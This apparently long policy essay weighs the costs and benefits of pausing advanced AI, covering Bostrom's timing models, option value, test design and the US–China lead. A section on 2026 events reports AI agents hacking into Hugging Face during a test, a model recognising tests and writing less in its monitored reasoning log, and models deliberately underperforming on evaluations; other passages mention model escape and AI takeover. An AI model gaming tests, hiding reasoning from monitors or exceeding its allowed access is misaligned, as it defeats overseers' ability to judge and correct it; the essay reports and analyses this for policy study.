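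Averages can also make a terrible outcome look acceptable, so raising average life expectancy is evidently not enough to make a launch right. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die. The calculation for launching now or never therefore gives the same answer whether the launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 97% of people, if survivors get 1,400 years each. Almost nobody would agree to a launch in the second case, even though it is arguably better than the first because the survivors could have children.

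### How much depends on near-immortality

Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections that kill healthy 20-year-olds. But in the same model, the case for speed is much weaker if superintelligence is very good at medicine but doesn't abolish ageing. Suppose a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by a tenth a year, the best wait would rise from eight months to almost eleven years. This calculation keeps Bostrom's own high death rate.

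Some people also think that someone who reaches 70 has had most of what life can offer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would justify much longer delays. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

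Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, since most of us would still be alive. He tests the effect of a sharp fall in death rates, but his main results leave out the chance that this will happen. Anyone who expects the narrower medical tools of the next 20 years to extend life considerably should therefore want to wait longer than those results suggest.

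### Quoting the result without its limits

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Kulveit predicted that people would ignore this caveat and use the paper as a motte-and-bailey, arguing for something bold and retreating to something modest when challenged. An advocate might say that philosophy supports speeding up AI, then, when someone objects, reply that the paper is only a calculation for people who care only about their own years of life.

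Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself that escape route. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for later, and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. Bostrom concedes that such misuse is plausible, but says his writing would lose whatever value it has if he tried much harder to stay on message.

The critics have a point about the wording. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that this holds only if we ignore future people. In the version on his own website, he calls it "clear" that we would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version he writes "plausible", which fits his results better. Still, he limits the paper to existing people in its subtitle and explains that restriction before giving any numbers,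 so a politician who leaves it out misrepresents him.

### Would AI successors preserve the future?

On the impersonal view, extinction is so bad mainly because it would prevent a valuable future. Some people reply that much of that value might survive an AI takeover even if no humans did, as long as the AIs that replaced us were conscious, lived well and went on to explore and create. Häggström calls people who would welcome such a replacement AI successionists, and notes that Bostrom has not joined them.

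An advocate of speed can combine this with the person-affecting argument. If only people alive today count, we should hurry in order to save them, and if future beings count too, AIs can be those beings. These arguments are consistent, but the second doesn't make up for the harm to the people a takeover would kill. Anyone who cares about those people would still need the launch to be better, on balance, for people alive today.

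The argument also depends on the share of the future's value, v, that the AIs would preserve, since a takeover would destroy only the remaining 1 − v. In the earlier example, where other dangers carried a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a two-year delay had to lower the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AIs would preserve half of the value, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 points, and if they would preserve 90%, by about 2 points. So the argument can justify moving much faster only if v is high.

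Nobody knows whether it is. A system might be brilliant at engineering without having any experiences, and a galaxy full of its factories would then contain no happiness. It might also create minds that suffer, which would make v negative. AIs willing to kill eight billion people also seem unlikely to treat later beings well. Uncertainty about v is itself a reason to wait, because researchers could use the time to learn which systems are conscious and what they want.

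One commenter on Bostrom's paper, who defends person-affecting views, thought that even AIs without human values should at least be able to form peaceful coalitions with other civilisations. He compared launching an uncontrolled AI to bringing an antisocial child to a birthday party when you could have taught it manners first. Bostrom sets aside both alien civilisations and the moral status of digital minds in the 2026 paper, so the paper can't settle the question.

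### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones considers wealth as well as length of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom describes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the AI should run depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

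A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI makes everyone 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption in every later year by 10%. It also adds a 1% chance of losing each of those years, which is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger than the loss, so the planner keeps running the AI.

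But as people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year, because the loss from continuing then equals the gain. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, reaching that point takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction by then is about 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it takes about four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, and the growth rate and the yearly risk are also guesses.

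The planner will tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does for someone who is already rich. Medical advances are therefore a much better reason than prosperity to accept a risk of extinction, but only if an advocate can show that the cures depend on taking that risk.

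## Judging what waiting would reveal about the harms of deployment

So far the risk of catastrophe has been an assumed number, such as 10% or 20%. Nobody knows the true risk, and one reason to wait is to learn more about it.

Critics often complain that advocates of speed treat the harm of waiting as certain and leave out the harm of acting because it is uncertain. For example, an advocate might give a death toll for a six-month delay, then dismiss the risk of an engineered disease as speculation. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* is milder. It accepts that a pause may be advisable but argues that, because a pause would delay AI's benefits, our fears should be based on more than speculation.

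That is a reasonable demand, but it also applies to hoped-for benefits, since the cures a future model might find are forecasts too. And an unlikely harm can still matter if it is large enough.

The critics' complaint can be abused too. Anyone can imagine a disaster, and a critic who won't say how likely it is has left out as much as an advocate of deployment who ignores the risk. Uncertainty alone favours neither side, but it does favour waiting if we couldn't undo a mistake and would know more by the time we had to choose.

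### Irreversibility and option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. Economists worked out the idea in the 1970s, mostly using forests as their example. The classic paper is Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that keeps a forest can still clear it later, but it can't reverse the decision once the forest is gone.

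OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farmland. The government knows what the farmland is worth, but not what the forest is worth, because the forest might contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it contains that information and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case.

Suppose the two cases are equally likely and clearing the forest today is worth 200. Keeping it for ever is worth 190 on average, so clearing it comes out ahead in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if not. Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average, 30 more than clearing today, and that difference is the option value.

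Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Waiting has this value only if the government learns something. If it would know no more next year than it does now, waiting would be worth 190 at best, and the government should clear the forest today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, makes the same point about his original model with Arrow.

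Option value can also be small. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

An advocate of speed can fairly point out that waiting is irreversible too, since patients who die during a delay don't come back. The OECD notes a similar problem with climate change, where acting early commits money that we can't recover and acting late allows warming that we can't reverse. But a year's delay, though it loses that year's patients, leaves us free to deploy the next year, while extinction would leave no one to make any further choices.

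### How good a test has to be

In this invented example, a new AI system is worth 100 if it is safe, and 3 of that comes in the first year. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it does no good and causes an irreversible loss of 1,000. Deploying it now is worth

95% × 100 − 5% × 1,000 = 45

Suppose we wait a year for a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems but also wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. A safe system is now worth 97, because we have lost the first year, so waiting is worth

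95% × 90% × 97 − 5% × 20% × 1,000 ≈ 73

The table shows how much this depends on the test.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 45 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 42 |
| Wait for a test that catches 20% of dangerous systems | 43 |
| Wait for a test that catches 40% | 53 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% | 73 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 92 |

Every test except the perfect one wrongly stops 10% of safe systems. A test with that error rate must catch at least 24% of dangerous systems to make the wait worthwhile. Someone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what people will do during it and what they expect to find out.

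The main drawback of the 80% test is that it wrongly stops safe systems, which reduces the value of waiting by about 9, while the lost year reduces it by about 3. An advocate of speed may do more good by asking for a more accurate test than for an earlier date.

The case for waiting also depends on the harm being permanent. If we could switch off a dangerous system after losing only 20, deploying now would be worth 94 and waiting for the 80% test would be worth 83. So it makes sense to deploy a heart monitor and correct its faults as they appear, but perhaps not to do the same with a frontier model that could design a virus.

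### Adopting a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some industries won't be able to switch back.

Their rule is to switch an industry to the new technology when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the damage. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, leaves half of the industries using the technology unable to switch back, and does damage worth one to five times what those industries produce.

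If no disaster occurs, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. Industries where the damage would be smallest should adopt it first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

Adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. Faster growth calls for slower adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison. If the damage would be smaller than the benefit, industries should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

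The 40-year figure shouldn't be used as a timetable for AI. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses almost nothing in the early years, and the model's formula implies that no industry should switch for about 18 years. If the new technology started out 10% better, the first industries would switch after nine or ten years, though full adoption would come only about four years sooner. The model also doesn't work for growth above its 4% discount rate, and Amodei expects AI to progress much faster than that.

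A more basic problem with using the model against the humanitarian argument is that the model is better suited to lost income than to lost lives. The household in it lives forever, so it can enjoy next year whatever it misses this year, but a patient with six months to live can't.

Private firms tend to adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting industries where the possible harm is small use the technology freely, while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. A hospital could then use a model to draft notes before anyone connected one to a power grid.

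### Learning only by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Advocates of speed often argue instead that much of what matters shows up only in use. In *Cochrane's Law*, chandsooran passes on a historical version of this argument, in which people dealt with the dangerous side effects of looms, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power as those effects appeared.

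*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much the assumption matters. In its model, the more widely people use AI, the more likely they are to discover that it is harmful.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and there is a 30% chance that it is. Deploying it in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 30% × 4), but by the end of that period, full use has shown us whether it is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe, in which case we continue and gain 1. Otherwise we stop. The second period is therefore worth 0.7 on average, and deployment is worth 0.5 overall. A regulator who waited for the risk to fall before allowing any use would wait forever, because without use there would be no evidence.

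If we couldn't stop, full use would lose 0.2 in both periods, and it would be better not to start. With a lower risk of 20%, it would be best to start with about two-thirds of full use, which is enough to learn a lot without committing everyone. So the advocates' point about learning is sound where we can withdraw the technology, but much weaker where we can't.

Harm can also take a long time to notice. Oman Observer recalls that Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. People eventually learned from use that leaded petrol poisoned them and Freon damaged the ozone layer, and they banned both, but only after the harm was done. Nobody could learn from a deployment that killed everyone. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, says that, except for people who are really worried, "the case for a pause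 is a case for learning about those harms".

### Moving fast, then pausing

If the best evidence comes from the system itself, pausing late may be better than pausing early. Bostrom assumes in his basic timing model that safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate. He then drops this assumption and divides the work into phases.

Before the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones, so their progress is moderate. Once it exists, they can study it directly, run it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and moderate progress for several years after that. Progress then becomes very slow because only the hardest problems are left.

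Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and three months of work would cut it to 14%. At the actual world death rate, about 0.19% of people would die during those months, so the pause is easily worthwhile. Now suppose a further year would cut the risk only from 14% to 13.7%. Another 0.76% of people would die during that year, so on the person-affecting view it would be better to launch.

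In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after reaching this point lasts between a few months and a few years. Safety work is so productive at this point that it can make sense to hurry to reach it. In one case, the system would normally take five years to build, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

This advice is risky to follow halfway. A country that hurried and then failed to pause would have given up the early safety work and gained nothing. By then, investors would have spent their money and customers would be waiting, so this may be the hardest time to stop. Rodriguez adds that hackers can steal a finished model, and that a capable enough model might try to escape. Bostrom considers a version in which the death rate doubles once such systems exist, which makes the best pauses somewhat shorter. That version covers new dangers to the public, but it doesn't include a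 higher chance of the unreleased system escaping during a longer pause.

### A rule that responds to evidence

A fixed pause is flawed because it lasts just as long for a safe system as for a dangerous one. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first becomes available. The chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails a test equals the risk at the time.

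A single test result changes the risk estimate a lot. If we ignore improvements between tests, passing one test lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and passing a second lowers it to about 12%. Failing the first test raises it to about 80%. The tests are good at separating terrible systems from passable ones, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

The best plan is therefore to let test results decide when to launch, rather than setting a date in advance. We launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests, and keep working on it if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's results, this usually means launching within a year or two, or later if the system started out very dangerous. Someone who wants a six-month pause could likewise say which results would end it early and which would extend it.

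Bostrom points out that the tests are worth having only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### What OpenAI's models revealed in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, not while working for customers. Amodei later cited the attack in his case for pacing. The attack shows that a company can discover some dangers before it releases a product, but also that holding back the release doesn't protect everyone, since the victim was another company.

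OpenAI also found that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez, the company responded by pausing its largest training run for a few weeks while it improved security and ran more tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

Some of these delays are better attributed to building something unsafe than to caution, though an advocate of speed might blame caution for them. Cruise lost far more time after its crash than a slower expansion would have taken. Suppose that skipping a two-week check creates a 20% chance of an accident that stops work for ten weeks. Skipping the check then saves no time on average, even if we ignore the victims. If the accident would stop work for a year, skipping the check loses more than eight weeks on average.

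The tests on Astra also revealed a problem with testing. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. Researchers sometimes check a model by reading its chain of thought, a written log of its reasoning, but when they told Astra that someone was reading the log, it wrote much less. By her account, OpenAI went ahead with the release even though the people who ran the tests had reported that they could not judge the model's safety.

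Astra may have behaved just as well when it didn't notice it was being tested, so recognising a test doesn't show that it cheated. But a pass is weaker evidence if a dangerous model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose that in Bostrom's model the system recognises half of its tests and always passes those. A first pass then lowers the average risk from 50% to about 40%, instead of to 20%, while a failure raises it as much as before.

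In the earlier example with the 80% test, a dangerous system that fooled the testers half the time would reduce the catch rate to 40%. Waiting would then be worth 53, which is still better than deploying now. If the system fooled them more than about 70% of the time, waiting a year for that test would no longer be worthwhile. A bad test is therefore a reason to deploy sooner, at least for someone who would deploy either way, but it would be more sensible to spend the year making tests that models can't recognise.

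Some tests are harder to fake, such as whether a model can find unknown security flaws in widely used software. Rodriguez treats this as a yes-or-no question, and for Astra the answer was yes. A model can't fake finding a flaw, but it can fail on purpose, and she says researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly when a good result might keep them from being deployed.

### A pause that never ends

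Advocates of speed also worry that a pause will never end. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong. A short moratorium might turn into a permanent ban, perhaps through repeated extensions. People might also pause too early, find nothing, and refuse to pause later when it would help. Or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends and nobody has had time to adapt.

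These are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. In the worked example, if a permanent ban is worth nothing and waiting for the 80% test is otherwise worth 73, waiting is still better than deploying now unless the delay has more than a 38% chance of becoming permanent. With the 40% test, the limit falls to 15%. So the risk of a permanent ban should count more against a pause that teaches us little.

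OpenAI's training pause ended after a few weeks, but that is only mildly reassuring about whether a pause imposed by a regulator would end. A company loses sales while it waits, so it wants to start again. A regulator has less reason to hurry, especially if the Friedmans were right that officials are blamed more for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful. If the law imposing a pause lapsed unless the legislature renewed it, those who wanted to continue the pause would have to persuade the legislature.

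Investors might also leave. Gans cites a finding that patents on implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability law might be extended, which suggests that even the threat of new rules can discourage inventors. But the threat in that case was lawsuits rather than a pause, and fewer patents don't always mean fewer useful devices. Investors would probably mind a short pause with a clear end less than an open-ended one.

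### Precaution against every option

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that we should guard against a serious harm even before we are sure it will happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this can forbid every option. Deploying a model might cause a catastrophe, and holding it back might let people die whom it would have saved, so the principle forbids both.

Sunstein's objection works well against strict versions of the precautionary principle. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and for safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody could show that the pause itself met that standard. Most people who quote the principle avoid this problem only by applying it to one option, acting or waiting, and not the other.

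It doesn't work against option value, which OECD presents as a more formal kind of precaution. Option value compares the harms of deploying and of waiting, and it sometimes favours deploying at once. In the worked example, a system that passes the 80% test still has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, but deploying it is worth 84 on average. A regulator who insisted on a risk below 1% would block it and lose that benefit. If she thinks the possible loss is 10,000 rather than 1,000, she is right to block it, because deploying it would then be worth about −20. But she has to explain why she expects such a large loss, and an advocate of speed can dispute her explanation.

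## Testing whether a rival would get there first

Even a well-designed pause could backfire on the United States if China carried on and overtook it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Even if he is right about the size of the lead, a pause might not let China overtake. If Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by learning from American models, a slower America would slow them down too. And if the Chinese government wants a different kind of AI, the two countries may not be competing to build the same thing.

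### How many months behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, its researchers take the best Chinese model's score and count back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and the longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

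This method gives the age of the American model that China has just matched, not how long China will take to match today's best one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines the gap as the time one country needs to develop what the other already has, which can be longer. In December 2025 no Chinese model had beaten o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so that wait had already lasted eight months.

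Epoch also has to date models by their public release. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in October. The gap is seven months by release date but nine by completion date. ChinaTalk's writer guesses that these unreleased models add about two months to the American lead.

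### Kimi K3 and the evidence that China is closer

The best evidence for a smaller gap comes from 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the China scholar Samm Sacks calls the American lead "narrow and fragile". MeriTalk reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March and found that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its limits on chip exports.

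A model can rank high and still be far behind the leader, just as a runner in third place can be ten minutes behind. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models. Its developer, Moonshot, had claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, but the American and British governments jointly judged it about six months behind in hacking ability, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

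Stanford's percentage is also hard to convert into months. Rogelberg (2026) describes a shrinking gap in Arena scores, which are based on people choosing which of two models' answers they prefer. On everyday questions, people may barely notice a difference between models that would matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a laboratory. Graylin relies partly on Chinese models' user numbers and low prices, which are better evidence of popularity than of ability.

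A study by Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to dismiss. NDTV reports that it put the best Chinese open-weight models (ones anyone can download) four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026, from any country, were four months behind on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so China probably did gain ground in the first half of the year.

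China may have since lost some ground. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models. It reports that Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, though a change in the tests accounts for part of the difference.

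These estimates range from two to nine months. A six-week delay like Anthropic's is shorter than any of them, so it wouldn't put China ahead even if Chinese companies needed no help from America. If the United States alone stopped for a year, China could take the lead if it advanced fast enough by itself.

### Sixteen times the compute, or nine

Compute, the computing power available for training and running AI, comes mostly from specialised chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States as a whole has about nine times as much AI compute as China, including chips outside the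 top laboratories. He also estimates that a single leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

These ratios can all be right because they compare different groups. If America had 900 chips and China had 100, the ratio between the countries would be nine to one. If America's top five laboratories held 480 of those chips and China's top five held 30, the ratio between those groups would be 16 to one. If each of the five American laboratories had 96 chips and one Chinese company had 27 of the 30, the ratio between one American laboratory and that company would be about 3.5 to one. The real estimates also come from different data, so some of the difference may be error. 80,000 Hours gives 16 as the ratio between the two countries, but in ChinaTalk's account of IFP's work it applies only to the top laboratories.

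Who builds the best model depends most on how many chips individual laboratories have relative to one another. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China could match the largest American training runs by concentrating its chips in one laboratory, despite having far fewer chips overall, though this will become harder if a single model needs millions of chips by 2030. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

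The national compute ratio matters more for how widely each country can use AI. Parrack supposes that China spends half of its compute on research and America spends the same amount. If China has one unit of compute in total and America has nine, China has half a unit left for everything else and America has eight and a half, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each spent as much on research as all of China, the ratio would be 14.

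IFP estimates that the 16-fold compute advantage would put America about 13 months ahead if Chinese companies learned nothing from American ones. It bases this on how models have improved with more compute in the past. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If a law made American laboratories use half as much compute, this lead would eventually fall to just under ten months. A cut of three-quarters would reduce it to six and a half. This is why ChinaTalk's writer thinks limits on compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

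That calculation may come to understate the loss as AI does more of the research, because a laboratory with more chips can also run more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. But this also means that America could give up some of its lead to improve safety and still go faster than China afterwards.

### How drafting works

America's compute advantage alone would suggest a lead of 13 months, but Chinese models are only about seven months behind. ChinaTalk attributes the difference to drafting, the progress a follower makes by learning from, copying or buying what the leader has already produced. The term comes from cycling, where riders save energy by staying close behind another rider, who shields them from the wind.

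Suppose an American laboratory spends a year teaching a model to repair software. It tries many methods, most of which fail, and then releases the model. A Chinese laboratory now knows that this can be done, and can learn roughly how from published research, gossip and new recruits. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several other companies produced their own within months.

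The Chinese laboratory can then put millions of questions to the American model and train its own model to give similar answers, which is called distillation. American computers produce the answers, so the laboratory can save its own chips for other work. Other Chinese laboratories can later distill from its model. CNAS (2026), a paper from an American security think tank, describes both effects. After a few months, the laboratory may also be able to buy the practice tasks on which the American model trained, for far less than the first buyer paid.

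Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can work very well on a narrow skill. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports this result and Anthropic's claim that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

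IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. That would leave China about 6.5 months behind, which is close to what Epoch measured. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The match with Epoch's figure gives the estimate some support, but the gap would be the same if Chinese laboratories had made up those months with better methods of their own.

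The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steadiness of the lag is a sign of copying, since independent developers wouldn't always finish a few months later. But the lag would also stay steady if both sides worked independently and progressed at the same rate. Epoch's Anson Ho suspects that the gap in ability has been stable because the gap in compute has been stable too.

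### If American companies held their models back

Many safety proposals would let companies keep building models but make them wait longer before release. A common fear is that China would use the wait to catch up. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would be waiting too, because they can't distill a model that nobody outside the company can use.

Suppose drafting saves China six months, so that it matches an American model after seven months with drafting and 13 without it. The table compares releasing the model as soon as it is ready with holding it back for six months.

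| | Released at once | Held back, and China loses all the drafting | Held back, and China loses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| America finishes the model | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| America releases it | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| China matches it | Month 7 | Month 13 | Month 7 |
| China's lag behind the release | 7 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| China's lag behind the finished model | 7 months | 13 months | 7 months |

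In the middle column, the public sees the same seven-month gap as before, but America's real lead has grown. In the last column, newspapers would report that China had almost caught up, though the American company would still have had the model seven months earlier. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because China would learn some things through gossip and new recruits before the release. If China lost half of the drafting, it would match the model in month ten, four months after the release.

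This protection ends once the delay exceeds the time China saves by drafting. If America held the model back for a year, China would still match it on its own in month 13, only one month after the American release. With a 14-month delay, China would release first.

A law that slowed training itself would reduce America's real lead. Suppose American laboratories worked at half speed for a year and so made six months' less progress. If China kept going at full speed, a nine-month lead would shrink to three months. But if half of China's progress depended on new American models, China would slow to three-quarters of its speed, and the lead would shrink only to six months. Amodei assumes in his September essay that China would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. If China depends this much on American models, democracies could slow down by more than that without falling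 behind.

### Weak points in the drafting argument

Nobody has measured the value of distillation directly, and Ho calls the evidence "patchy". Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models saved several-fold compute on one science test and far more on a mathematics test. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Kyle Chan told the House of Representatives' committee on China in written testimony that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Cheung (2026) reviewed Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* and concluded that distillation has become essential to China's rise in AI. These views are compatible, since a laboratory can invent some things and depend on copying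 for others.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways round the defences. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences probably won't be enough by themselves, because copying will still be worth the trouble. If the defences did work, America's lead would grow, but a later American slowdown would no longer slow China much. An advocate of pacing therefore can't count the same six months both as lead gained by blocking distillation and as the delay an American slowdown would cause in China.

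The compute estimates could also be wrong. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. IFP's count includes rented chips, but smuggled chips are hard to count. If America's true compute advantage were eightfold instead of 16-fold, its unaided lead would be just under ten months rather than 13. The supply of rented chips has since tightened, and Reuters reported that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had postponed releases as a result.

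Chinese chips will improve too. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by Huawei. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects China's main chipmaker, SMIC, to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, partly because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Ho thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is unsure what happens after that. A slowdown of a few months is therefore less likely to let China catch up than one of ten years.

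Theft is the most serious of these problems because it doesn't depend on release. A spy who copies a model's weights from the company's computers gets the whole model at once, and delaying release only gives him more time to do it. Parrack says the American lead is "functionally illusory" while other countries can steal it overnight, and he wants to use a slower pace to improve security.

The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much a follower can gain by copying the leader. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. The next month, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet agents. As Graylin notes, the American monopoly had lasted only four years.

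Finally, a rival that copies the leader may switch to original research. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake Claude. If America slowed down or cut off access, more Chinese companies might decide to do original research. They would probably lose time at first, but they would then be harder to slow down.

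### Talent, electricity, data and adoption

Some people who accept that Chinese models are behind still argue that China's other advantages will soon put it ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, calls this the "but China" bundle. People in Washington told her that America needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but when she asked how big, nobody had a clear answer.

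One claim is that China has more scientists and that its best researchers are coming home from America. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She adds that leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, though Ho estimates that junior staff at DeepSeek earn about half as much as their American counterparts, after adjusting for the cost of living. Qian's figures show that few researchers have gone back, but they leave out those who never left. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours says a growing number stay there to work.

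China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that it has less per person, but that seems irrelevant to me, because the number of people living around a data centre doesn't change how much power it needs. She argues more convincingly that electricity is useless for AI without chips. Cheap power lets China use less efficient chips, but it is still short of chips and memory, and an American slowdown wouldn't change that.

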